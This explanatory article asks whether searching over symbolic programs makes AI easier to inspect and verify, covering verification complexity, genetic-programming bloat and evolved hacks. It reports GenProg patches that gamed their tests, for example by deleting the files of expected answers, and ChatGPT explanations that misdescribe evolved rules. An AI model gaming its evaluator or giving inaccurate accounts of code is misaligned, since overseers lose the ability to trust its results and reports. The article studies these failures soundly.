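# Would searching over programs instead of circuits make AI easier to inspect and verify?

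## Programs, circuits, and what it means to audit them

Nearly every prominent AI system today is a neural network, a very large arrangement of additions, multiplications and simple thresholds whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network does well on examples. Nobody can read the resulting numbers the way a programmer reads code, which makes it hard to check a system before relying on it. An old proposal is to have a computer search over programs in a symbolic language instead, and keep the ones that do the task. The result would be source code, which people have decades of practice in reading, testing and proving things about.

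Whether searching over programs would make AI easier to inspect and verify depends a good deal on what we mean by a program and what kind of checking we have in mind.

### One task in two forms

A *circuit* is a fixed arrangement of simple operations with no open-ended loops. Data flows through it in one direction, and each operation runs once. In a Boolean circuit, the wires carry bits. A single pass through a neural network is also a circuit, with numbers on the wires. A *program* is a set of instructions in a symbolic language, which may include loops, conditions and named parts.

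Take the parity of n bits: the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and 0 if it is even. As a program:

```
p = 0
for each bit b in the input:
    p = p XOR b
return p
```

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. On the input 1011, p takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 is right, since there are three ones. The same four lines work on four bits or four million. A circuit for n = 4 looks like this:

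```
g1  = x1 XOR x2
g2  = x3 XOR x4
out = g1 XOR g2
```

On the input 1011, g1 is 1, g2 is 0 and the output is 1. If only AND, OR and NOT gates are available, each XOR takes four of them, because a XOR b equals (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), so the whole circuit takes twelve. The circuit accepts only four bits, so five bits need a new circuit, and n bits need n − 1 XOR gates.

A loop with a time limit turns into a circuit by *unrolling*. Allow the parity loop four passes and write its body out four times:

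```
p1 = 0  XOR x1
p2 = p1 XOR x2
p3 = p2 XOR x3
p4 = p3 XOR x4
```

This circuit is a chain and the other was a tree, but they compute the same function. The same method works for any program that uses a fixed amount of memory and runs for at most T steps. The circuit starts with a row of wires that hold the initial contents of memory, followed by T identical layers of gates, each of which computes the contents one step later. If the program finishes early, the remaining layers copy the answer forward.

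Conversely, one can put a loop around a circuit. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, there is a neural network that reproduces the machine's run exactly when its output is repeatedly fed back in as the next input. The network has at most four neurons in a layer, and each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The network stores each bit of the machine's tape as a base-4 digit, with 1 standing for zero and 3 for one, so the tape 10 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 opens a gap between the numbers that begin with 1 and those that begin with 3. The network needs this gap to treat the two cases differently because it computes a continuous function.

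Similarly, each pass through a large language model's network is a circuit that yields one token (a word or part of one), and a loop around the network feeds that token back in. So the distinction between circuits and programs is not the same as the distinction between neural and symbolic systems.

### Ways of searching

The simplest program search lists every program in order of length and tests each one. The number of candidates grows quickly, since twenty symbols make about ten trillion strings of length ten, so practical systems prune the search. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, describes a version that starts with a blank program, fills it in by the rules of the language's grammar, and uses automatic deduction to discard partial programs that no completion could make correct. Other systems translate the language and the requirements into one large constraint and use a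 solver to find a program that satisfies it.

Evolution starts with a *population* of random candidate programs. An *evaluator*, which is a piece of code or a set of tests, scores each candidate, and the better scorers are more likely to become parents. Their offspring differ from them by mutation (a randomly chosen piece is replaced with a random new one) or by recombination (two parents swap pieces). The evaluator then scores the new generation, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. When the changes are random, this is *genetic programming*. In *LLM-driven evolution*, a large language model writes the changes, and the rest of the loop stays much the same.

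In the random version, the score guides the search, which can fail badly on a problem like four-bit parity. A program that takes the XOR of three of the four bits gives the right answer on exactly half of the sixteen inputs, and so does a program that always answers 0. If the evaluator counts right answers, both programs get the same score, so selection can't favor the one that is closer to a solution.

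Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the circuit's weights but not its layout. The training procedure uses calculus to find, for each weight, which direction would lower the error and how steeply. It moves every weight slightly in that direction and repeats. This scales to billions of weights because each step computes a direction for all of them, but it requires that small changes have small effects. Symbolic code does not meet this requirement, because swapping a plus for a minus may change its behaviour completely. Chaudhuri describes hybrid systems that choose a program's structure by symbolic search and then fit its numerical constants by gradient descent.

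An idealised search underlies all of these. The *description length* of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A table with the parity of every 20-bit input has 1,048,576 entries, but a few lines of code can print it, so its description length is small. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the old preference for simple explanations into a rule for prediction, now called *Solomonoff induction*. The rule takes every program that reproduces the data so far, gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), and combines the programs' predictions using those weights. Its total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which depends on how complex that predictor is. The rule is incomputable, and even its known approximations take exponential time.

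### Reading a thing and proving things about it

*Inspecting* an artifact means reading it and correctly predicting or explaining its behaviour. *Verifying* it means proving that, on every input in a stated range, it meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must or must never do. People who call for auditable AI systems often want both, but it is easy to have one without the other.

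Chaudhuri gives an example of a short program that labels footage of laboratory mice. A system called NEAR found it by searching a small language made for the purpose. The program labels a moment as a "sniff" if the two mice are close together or their accelerations differ only slightly. This rule is easy to follow, but the program's accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network on the same task, so it would fail any specification that required every label to be correct.

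Even here, reading takes some care, because the code contains numbers that the English summary leaves out. If a positive score counts as a yes, the program applies the acceleration test to pairs more than about 12.8 units apart and labels a closer pair as sniffing only when the distance is below about 8.5. A pair between those distances gets a no whatever its accelerations, which the English summary doesn't mention.

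For the opposite case, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks side by side. Each has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The weights of the first are all 0, 1 or −1, and it computes

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2).

The last two terms always add up to x2, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same layout but uses weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and Bollig says it is less clear what this one computes. The inputs (3, 2) give 3.049, (4, 9) give 9.026, and (4, 93) give 92.79. One might guess from these outputs that it also roughly computes the maximum.

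Yet a one-line proof shows that this network's output is at least 0.07 on every input. The three weights leading into the output are positive, a ReLU neuron never produces a negative number, and the last layer adds 0.07. The proof doesn't require knowing what the network is for. It also refutes the guess that the network computes the maximum, since on (−5, −5) the maximum is −5 and the network gives 0.07.

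Verification also requires someone to write a specification, which can be difficult. Bollig observes that anyone who could state mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network to find them. Verifying the mouse program would similarly require a definition of sniffing. People can specify narrower properties for such systems, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network gives the same answers as the large one it replaces. Proving any of these properties is useful, but it does not prove that the system does its job.

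### What theory says about checking

One would expect programs to be easier to verify than neural networks. As a general matter it is the other way round.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, so long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as containing an "if". To see why it holds, suppose a tool could tell, for every program, whether it computes parity. For any program A and input w, we could write a program B that runs A on w, ignores the result, and then runs the parity loop on its own input. B computes parity if A halts on w, and never answers if A runs forever. The tool could therefore be used to decide whether A halts on w, which Alan Turing had already shown no procedure can do for all programs and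 inputs.

*Rice's theorem* applies only to tools that must handle every program without making a mistake or giving up. It does not rule out tools that err on one side only, such as one that rejects some good programs but never passes a bad one, or proofs about particular programs. For example, the parity loop can be proved correct for inputs of every length in two steps. Before the first pass, p is 0, which is the parity of no bits, and each pass keeps p equal to the parity of the bits so far.

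Rice's problem does not arise for finite circuits. The parity circuit for four bits has sixteen possible inputs, and one can try them all. With 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19, which is too many to try. A neural network takes real numbers, so its inputs cannot all be listed, but a ReLU network can be checked case by case. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once one fixes which neurons do which, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check. With m neurons there are at most 2^m such cases. Bollig gives the argument in logical form. Any question about a ReLU network that can be expressed with sums and comparisons of real numbers can be translated into a formal language that has a decision procedure.

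The number of cases makes verification hard, and there is probably no way around this in general. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set. Such an input can be checked quickly once found, but finding one is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody has a fast general method. The problem remains NP-complete even when the network has a single layer and the specification is simple. Earlier proofs of NP-completeness contained flaws, which the paper repairs. Its later version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), contrasts this problem with ordinary software, where reaching a bad state depends on the length of the path to it. In a single pass through a network, the path length is fixed, and the difficulty lies in the choice of input.

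When a network runs in a loop, the difficulty of verifying it again depends on how many steps it can take. Bournez and colleagues show this for networks four neurons wide, changing only the time limit. They ask whether some starting point in a given region leads to a target region within T steps. If T is written in unary, so that a limit of a million takes a million marks, the problem is NP-complete. In binary, a million takes only twenty digits, so a short input can specify an enormously long run. The problem then becomes NEXP-complete, which means that provably no efficient algorithm can solve it. With no limit on T, it is undecidable, as Rice's theorem would lead one to expect.

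Bournez and colleagues are careful to note that these are worst cases. Their construction stretches distances fourfold every time it shifts the tape, and they believe the upper levels don't apply to networks whose steps cannot stretch distances. The analysis alone also doesn't explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Practical details can make verification harder as well as easier. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reviews results for quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits, as real hardware often does. Checking specifications about those bits is PSPACE-hard, a big step up in complexity from the idealised case. The review also cites an undecidability result for networks that act repeatedly on an environment, where the specification concerns how events unfold over time.

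The usual response is to restrict the language. If every loop has a fixed bound, every program halts and unrolls into a circuit, and its properties become decidable again, though deciding them may be slow. For some tasks, limiting memory works better. Parity can be computed by a *finite automaton* with only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches between them, and reading a 0 changes nothing. We can verify this machine by writing the specification as a second automaton, running the two side by side, and looking for a reachable pair of states in which they disagree. With two states each, there are four pairs, of which only two are reachable, and the machines agree in both. This verifies the machine for inputs of every length, which checking a single parity circuit could not do. For automata that read endless inputs, Bollig gives the corresponding general result that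 deciding whether such a machine accepts any input takes time linear in its states and transitions.

A finite automaton has limited memory, so it cannot tell whether an input of arbitrary length has as many ones as zeros. A *domain-specific language*, a small programming language made for one kind of task, can also give up some capability in exchange for easier verification, if its designer chooses the restrictions well. So when a program found by search is easy to verify, that may be largely due to choices the language's designer made before the search began.

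### The case for searching over programs

*Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program from examples or a specification. Chaudhuri surveys neurosymbolic program synthesis, in which the program may combine symbolic code with neural network components, and gives four arguments for it.

The first advantage of programs is generalization. A suitable language lets people build what they know about a task into the search, and a loop works on data of any length by construction, as in the parity program. A neural network trained on a modest number of examples often fails at such step-by-step tasks. The second advantage is reuse. A system called DreamCoder searched for programs that fit simulated data from physics equations. It started with basic operations on lists and numbers and built a library that included vector addition and the dot product, which it could use on later problems.

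On this account, interpreting a program means "reading its code step by step" and knowing what the language's basic operations mean. For proving safety, formal methods tend to be efficient only on programs that are small or can be checked part by part, and Chaudhuri points out that neural networks are neither. Symbolic code can also contain a neural network that nobody understands. Verification can treat that network as if it might output anything, and a proof that the surrounding code keeps the system safe under that assumption also holds for the real network.

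This is a good case, but the last two grounds depend on conditions that a search may not meet. Reading a program step by step works when it has few steps, and checking it is efficient when it is small or divides into parts that can be checked separately. The mouse classifier was short because NEAR minimises the sum of the error rate and a *structural cost* that rises with every grammar rule the program uses. A search that scored only accuracy would have had no such penalty to keep the program to one condition.

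Chaudhuri concedes two broad difficulties. First, the number of possible program structures explodes. Second, the right language and constraints for a task are hard to write down, and needlessly restrictive ones hurt performance. Large language models help with both, since they can propose whole programs and turn informal statements into formal ones.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

One can accept the value of programs and still dispute the contrast with circuits. A hypothesis that circulates widely among researchers at the leading AI companies and those who study the internals of trained networks is that deep learning is already a search for programs. Gradient descent looks nothing like listing code in order of length, but it may also arrive at a compact procedure composed of simple pieces that each handle a few inputs, and so be a workable approximation of Solomonoff induction.

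Some of the evidence comes from inside the networks. A small network trained on addition modulo 113 learned to do it with trigonometry. In InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, the neurons that respond to cars draw on neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn draw on detectors for shapes and edges. Other categories use the same edge detectors. Further evidence comes from shuffling the labels on training pictures. A standard image network trained on real labels does well on new pictures, but when the same network is trained on random labels, it memorises them and learns nothing useful. The network's capacity is the same in both cases, so capacity cannot explain the difference. A preference for short procedures could explain it, because a short procedure exists for the real labels but not for the random ones.

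The hypothesis has gaps. Cases as clean as the addition network are rare, and researchers have only partly explained large language models. It is also unclear what it would mean for a set of weights to contain a program. As the weights change smoothly from one network's to another's, the behaviour changes smoothly too, so there is no obvious point at which a subroutine appears. Nor has anyone explained how a local search could find short programs efficiently, when every direct approach to Solomonoff's ideal takes exponential time. Specialists in program synthesis object that it is hardly new to claim that a network combines intermediate results and prefers fairly simple solutions, and it is fair to ask what else it could be doing.

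For auditing, we need only the weaker claim that a trained network may contain an orderly procedure and still be unreadable. For example, researchers studied the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games, as neuroscientists study a brain, recording from single transistors and disabling them one at a time to see which games failed. The chip was running programs, but these methods did not recover them, because a subroutine has no simple counterpart at the level of a transistor.

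If something similar holds for neural networks, then program search and gradient descent may find much the same procedures and differ in how easy their results are to read. A symbolic language supplies parts with known meanings, like XOR or the distance between two mice. These parts help a reader less when the search leaves many of them in the program, and an evaluator that only counts right answers gives the same score to a four-line parity program and a four-thousand-line one.

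## Genetic programming: how evolved programs fill with useless code

Genetic programming rarely returns anything as short as the four-line parity program. Its users noticed early on that evolved programs keep growing after they stop improving, and named this growth *bloat*. Most of the extra material is *neutral code*, which can be changed or removed without affecting the program's output. Anyone who wants to read an evolved program first has to find its *effective code*, the parts that do affect the output, and there may be very little of it.

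### Six inputs and a million nodes

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let bloat continue far longer than anyone had before. The task was the six-input multiplexer, in which two of the six bits form an address from 0 to 3 and the correct output is whichever of the other four bits has that address. Each candidate was a tree with inputs at its leaves and an AND, OR, NAND or NOR gate at every other node, combining the two branches below it (NAND and NOR are AND and OR with the output flipped). Such a tree is technically a circuit, since it has no loops, but the search handles it like any other symbolic program.

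The evaluator ran each tree on all 64 possible inputs and counted the right answers. The population was 500 trees. To make a child, the system drew seven trees at random, took the best as the first parent, and picked a second parent the same way. It then copied the first parent and replaced a random subtree in the copy with a random subtree from the second parent. The system did not use mutation or reward trees for being small.

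A person can solve this task with a short tree. The expression

```
pick(s, a, b) = (a NAND s) NAND (b NAND (s NAND s))
```

gives a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, and it has nine nodes. Using one such expression to choose between two others gives the whole multiplexer in 25 nodes.

In Langdon's first run, generation 312 was the first in which every tree got all 64 inputs right. A typical tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, 111 of them effective, and one from generation 500 had 16,831, with 141 effective. The run ended after 5,355 generations, when a tree hit the limit of a million nodes. The effective code had averaged 497 nodes. Langdon then tried ten runs with no size limit and only 50 trees each, for up to 100,000 generations. The largest tree reached 115 million nodes, and only two of the ten runs solved the task.

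These trees are easy to verify, whatever their size, because 64 tests cover every input. They are harder to read, since even without the neutral code, 497 nodes is about twenty times the length of the hand-made solution. Langdon counts everything outside the blocked parts of a tree as effective, including detours such as NOT NOT x.

### How a subtree comes to do nothing

We can build neutral code by hand. NOT is not among the four gates, but x NAND x does the same job, so x AND (x NAND x) is "x and not x", which is 0 whatever x is. Now let W be a working multiplexer and S any subtree at all:

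```
zero = x AND (x NAND x)
pad  = zero AND S
tree = W OR pad
```

Since 0 AND anything is 0, pad is always 0. W OR 0 is W, so the tree gives the right answer no matter what S contains. If W has 25 nodes and S has 10,000, the whole tree has 10,032 nodes, and a randomly chosen cutting point falls inside S 99.7% of the time. The child then works exactly as well as its parent.

Blocked subtrees like S were common in Langdon's trees, but they explained only part of why children were so rarely damaged. The larger part of the explanation was subtrees so deep that their output had become constant. A gate turns two bits into one, so it usually loses information. A single input is 1 in half of the 64 cases, while the AND of two inputs is 1 in only a quarter of them. After enough layers of gates, the output may be the same in all 64 cases. Everything below a gate with constant output is useless, though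 a change there could in principle make the output vary again.

Over the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only in code below a constant. This is because cutting points are random and nearly all the nodes sit below constants, as in the hand-built tree. In a population of 500, that leaves two children per generation with a change anywhere else. On average, 0.8 of those two (40%) gave some wrong answers, compared with 1.9 of the other 498 (0.4%).

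### Why programs grow

One explanation of bloat is that long programs far outnumber short ones. With Langdon's gates and inputs, there are 144 trees with one gate, 6,912 with two and 414,720 with three. Many of the longer trees compute the same functions as shorter ones, and adding padding like S can produce any number of further copies. Langdon and Poli argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that once a search stops finding improvements, it mostly finds new versions of what it already has, and most of the possible versions are long. Langdon adds in a tutorial that above some threshold length, the proportion of programs with each behaviour becomes roughly constant. The number of programs that solve a task would then grow as fast as the total number of programs.

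In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli conclude that selection causes the growth, based mainly on a comparison of runs with and without selection. Langdon, Soule and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, also trace bloat mainly to the exponential shape of the space of programs, and they developed new ways of producing offspring that cause much less of it. *Genetic Programming Bloat with Dynamic Fitness*, a sequel of sorts to the first paper, examines whether programs grow because the evaluator rewards children for merely repeating their parents. In its experiments on programs that steer an artificial ant, heavy penalties for children that behaved like their parents had surprisingly little effect, and programs kept growing.

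The other main explanation is protection. Random changes to working code usually do harm, so a program with a lot of neutral code has more offspring that still work. In his dissertation, Soule tested this idea on three quite different problems and found that protection was definitely a cause but could not account for all the growth. He proposed *removal bias* to explain the rest. Removing a large subtree will probably remove some effective code, so the children that still work tend to have lost only a small piece. The replacement can be any size, so the surviving children are slightly larger than their parents on average.

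Langdon's multiplexer data fit both effects, though not equally. One typical run produced 6,695 damaged children whose parents both had perfect scores. More than half (3,428) were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 2,018 were larger, as removal bias would predict. But 90% of those parents were smaller than the population average. Small trees therefore lost more of their offspring, which kept pushing the average size up for thousands of generations while almost every tree had a perfect score.

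If protection drives the growth, the growth should stop once damage becomes rare. A cut hits the effective core with a probability of roughly core size divided by tree size. With one cut per child, the expected number of hits per generation falls below one when

tree size > population size × core size.

For Langdon's main runs this gives 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes, and for the small populations about 25,000. Beyond that size hardly any selection remains, and tree size should drift up and down, as it did in the ten small-population runs. The median of their average tree sizes was 42,507 nodes, the same order of magnitude as the prediction, although individual runs grew millions of nodes above it before shrinking again.

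The two explanations are compatible, since counting explains why there are so many long programs that behave alike, and protection explains why selection keeps them. Neither depends on the multiplexer. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) expected more bloat in runs that relied mainly on recombination, but found more in runs that relied mainly on mutation. They suggest that mutation was more destructive than recombination on their problems, which would fit the protection explanation. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still lists protection as a prominent theory and notes that giving every program a fixed length helps contain bloat. In LLM-driven evolution, the language model that writes the changes has its own length biases, so the counting argument may not apply.

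### Cutting the useless code out

Banzhaf and Bakurov argue, however, that nobody needs to read the neutral code, because only the part of the tree that determines behaviour needs explaining. Borrowing terms from biology, they call that part the phenotype and the full tree, which the search manipulates, the genotype.

They tested this on *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a table of data. Their procedure for extracting the phenotype records every subtree's output on each row of the training data, then lists all pairs of subtrees whose outputs agree to five decimal places. It replaces the largest subtree on the list with its smallest equivalent, drops whatever the large one contained, and repeats until the list is empty. This removes dead branches and also shortens code that affects the result. If X1 + X1 + X1 appears in one part of the tree and 3 × X1 in another, the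 procedure replaces the longer with the shorter. It would also remove the NOT NOT x detours that Langdon's count leaves in.

The approximate version allows small differences between subtrees. At the 10% setting, it treats two subtrees as equivalent if the difference between them is in the smallest tenth of all the differences in that tree. For example, X0 + X3 becomes X0 if X3 is always small.

Banzhaf and Bakurov tested this on five real data sets, including house prices, the heating needs of buildings and the strength of concrete, with 100 trees evolving for 100 generations and no depth limit. Exact simplification made the trees two to three times smaller. Approximate simplification made them ten to twenty times smaller and improved the average error of the population. However, it made the best trees, which are the ones people would use, much less accurate. Under the rougher settings, their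 error barely fell over the run. In an example from the concrete slump data, exact simplification removed one branch that the tree multiplied by zero, while the rougher settings reduced the tree to a single node. Part of the problem may be that the cut-off is relative to the tree's own differences, so something will usually fall below it, however much it matters.

The remaining factor of two or three is small compared with the 99% neutral code in the multiplexer trees. The exact phenotypes also grew after some generations, though much more slowly than the full trees, so some of the growth was in code that affects the output.

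"Exact" has a limit here too, because the procedure compares outputs only on the training data. Suppose X2 equals 1 in every row of that data. The subtree X1 × X2 then has the same outputs as X1, so the procedure replaces it with X1. If the program later runs with X2 = 5, the original subtree's output is five times that of its replacement. Langdon's trees do not have this problem because his 64 test cases cover every possible input, so a subtree that is constant on all of them is always constant. A regression formula takes real numbers, so no table of examples can prove that a subtree is constant on all inputs.

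An inspector would want to see a branch that does nothing on the training data but acts on unusual inputs, and the procedure deletes it. Deploying the simplified program instead of the original at least ensures that the inspector studies the code that runs. But the simplified program is different from the one the search found, so someone has to check it afresh.

Algebraic simplification avoids the problem by using only rules that hold for every input, such as x + x = 2x. But when Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues tried a computer algebra package during evolution, running times became far longer. Using it on the finished formulas made little difference.

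Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, accept that pruning will change the formula but ask for better evidence that the change is harmless. Their method looks for constants that could be set to zero or infinity or merged with one another, prunes the formula accordingly, and refits the remaining constants. It keeps the change only if the error stays within a set tolerance under cross-validation, which fits the formula to most of the training data and tests it on the rest, eight times.

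The pruning was tested on formulas evolved for two artificial problems with ten inputs, five of them irrelevant, and error was measured against the true function on 1,000 new points. In five of six conditions, the typical formula was smaller and more accurate after pruning. On one problem, pruning improved 70% of the formulas it changed when the data had little noise, and 96% when they had a lot. With only 50 data points, it improved only about half. So evolved formulas contain a good deal of structure that fits chance patterns in the data, and much of it can be removed safely, at least for inputs that resemble the training data, which are the only inputs cross-validation tests.

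### Making size count

One can penalize length during the search instead of removing useless code afterwards. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty for each node from the score, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In the multiplexer problem, a tree that consists of a single data input is right on 40 of the 64 cases. With a penalty of one point per node, it scores 39, the same as the perfect 25-node solution. With any higher penalty, the one-node tree beats the perfect solution, while a very low penalty allows long trees again.

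Many systems therefore treat error and size as separate goals and return a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, for a person to choose from. Limiting size also has a theoretical justification apart from readability. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives a bound in which one term is the logarithm of the number of tree structures the search may choose from. By the count given earlier, that logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the size limit, so a looser limit weakens the guarantee against overfitting.

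Recent systems do find shorter formulas. *GESR* (2026) compares methods on problems where all of them fit the data almost perfectly. On most data sets, its own formulas had fewer nodes on average than those of several mainstream methods. Trujillo (2026), in *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, assembles formulas piece by piece instead of evolving them, and tests this on problems where ordinary genetic programming tends to bloat. *Iterated Agent for Symbolic Regression* (2025) has language models propose formulas and give a reason for each, and reports compact results, including some in particle physics. But when *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) compared ways to fit constants, the most accurate method also produced the largest formulas. The smallest one it found on a standard aerofoil data set had 191 nodes.

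Pressure to be short can also remove something a reader would want. On one benchmark the true formula is

√(x0² + (x1x2 − 1/(x1x3))²),

and a popular size-penalising system called PySR consistently returned x1x2. This accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the data, and anyone can read it. It also leaves out two of the four variables. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, who report this result, point out that a domain expert would have found the missing structure meaningful.

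### Measuring what people can read

All of this work uses size as a stand-in for readability. *GENSR* (2026), for example, scores interpretability by the number of tokens in the equation. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) instead surveyed people online. They showed respondents randomly generated formulas and asked them to estimate the output for given inputs, or to say how the formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it ever becomes negative. Respondents also rated their confidence. These questions come close to what inspection requires because they test whether a reader can predict what the formula does.

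From 334 responses they fitted a score for readability, in per cent:

79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings of non-arithmetic operations.

Non-arithmetic operations include sines, roots and powers. The formula 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 has nine nodes and four operations, all arithmetic, and scores 75.3. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three nodes but scores 66.2, because it has two non-arithmetic operations, one nested inside the other. A search that minimises size would select sin(cos(x)), though most people would surely prefer the first formula.

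Virgolin and colleagues then ran the same evolutionary search twice on 13 data sets, once with this readability score as its second goal and once with formula size. Among the most accurate formulas, those evolved with the readability score had significantly lower training error on 12 of the 13 sets. The advantage was smaller on new data but held on most sets. These formulas used fewer functions like sine and logarithm, but they were often longer, which may account for some of their extra accuracy.

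The score was fitted to only 73 data points, which remained after answers about similar formulas were merged, and it explains about half of the variation among them. Nobody tested whether new readers did better with the evolved formulas; the judgement that these were "arguably more interpretable" came from looking at examples. A successor, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), replaces the shared score with an estimate of what each user finds readable. During the run, the user answers questions about the candidate formulas for which the estimate is least certain, and the answers are used to update it.

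### Having a language model explain the result

A language model might be able to explain an evolved program that is hard to read. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) try this on factory scheduling, where genetic programming evolves rules that decide which job goes next and on which machine. They gave ChatGPT a set of evolved rules and asked it to explain the patterns and write new rules, which they used as the starting population for another run. In simulations with ten machines and 5,000 jobs, this method beat ordinary genetic programming in three of six scenarios and matched it in the other three. The gains were small. In one scenario, the average time a job spends in the factory fell by about 1%.

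There is decent evidence that the language model helps the search, but the sample explanations Xu and colleagues provide do not hold up well. One of the rules multiplies a term by NIQ − NIQ, where NIQ is the number of operations in the queue, so the product is always zero, much like the padding we built by hand. ChatGPT's summary omits this and describes the rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work. The summary of another rule refers to slack, the time a job has to spare before its deadline, but slack is not among that rule's variables, which are transport time, two processing times, the number of operations remaining and two measures of the queue.

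Mayrhuber and colleagues built a check for errors of this kind. One language model describes a formula in words, and a second, which is given only the description, turns it back into a formula. A program then compares the two formulas on 200 random inputs. If they differ by more than a small tolerance, the first model writes a more detailed description. There are five levels of detail, from a single sentence about the overall trend to a full account of every term. A description that mentioned slack when the formula didn't contain it would probably fail.

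Of 250 runs across five data sets, 84% ended with a description that passed, most of them at one of the two lowest levels of detail. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, filled both roles, so a current model might well do better. Passing means only that the description matches the formula. On one data set, 90% of the runs passed even though the formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation in the data. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions help human readers and leave that to future work.

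The formulas were also very short. The three-node formula x1x2 passed every time, but only 62% of runs passed on the benchmark whose formulas had 12 to 17 nodes. The scheduling rule with the imaginary slack is longer still, at 27 nodes.

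## Programs that pass the test and miss the point

Langdon's multiplexer trees were bloated but correct, because the evaluator tested all 64 possible inputs. Few tasks allow exhaustive testing. Usually the evaluator can only check a program against some examples or a simulator, and a program can score well without doing what anyone wanted. An *evolved hack* is a solution that scores well by exploiting the gap between what the evaluator checks and what people wanted. Program search returns source code, so a reader might spot the hack before anyone relies on it.

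### Tall creatures and weightless aircraft

For decades, researchers in evolutionary computation mostly shared stories of evolved hacks by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 90 first-hand accounts and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, sorted into four categories. In the first, misspecified fitness functions, the score rewards something other than what the researcher meant. In the second, unintended debugging, the search exploits a bug in a simulator or other software. The other two are legitimate solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, and solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

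The researcher Krcah met the first problem twice while evolving simulated creatures, built from blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but others produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a motionless tower cannot raise. The next creatures had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled. Their score counted this as a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping. Krcah discovered what they were doing by watching them move.

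In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes on an aircraft carrier's arresting cable. The simulator estimated the forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, and gentler stops scored better. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, though Feldt had expected a long search. They scored well because of an overflow error. Computers often store a number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that doesn't fit can wrap round to zero (in eight bits, 255 + 1 gives 0). The controllers produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero.

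Reading the evolved controller would have helped only partly, because the mistake was in the simulator's arithmetic. Someone who noticed the enormous brake pressure would still have had to work out why it scored so well. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good, looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, found none, and then checked the simulator.

We can't tell from these stories how often a search ends in a hack, because they were chosen for being good stories. To know that, we need a case where someone went through all the results.

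### 414 patches, five of them correct

GenProg repairs faulty software by genetic programming. The user supplies the program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg makes variants of the program by deleting, inserting and replacing statements, and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. If a variant passes every test, GenProg outputs that variant's changes as a patch.

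Lehman and colleagues describe some of GenProg's odder results. One set of tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which counts as sorted. Other tests compared the output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and all the competing variants. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

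A 2012 paper reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs, including PHP and Python. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked all 414 reported patches. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output on every test input, and found that only 110 were. Five patches were correct, and these repaired two of the 105 defects. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one early return or exit.

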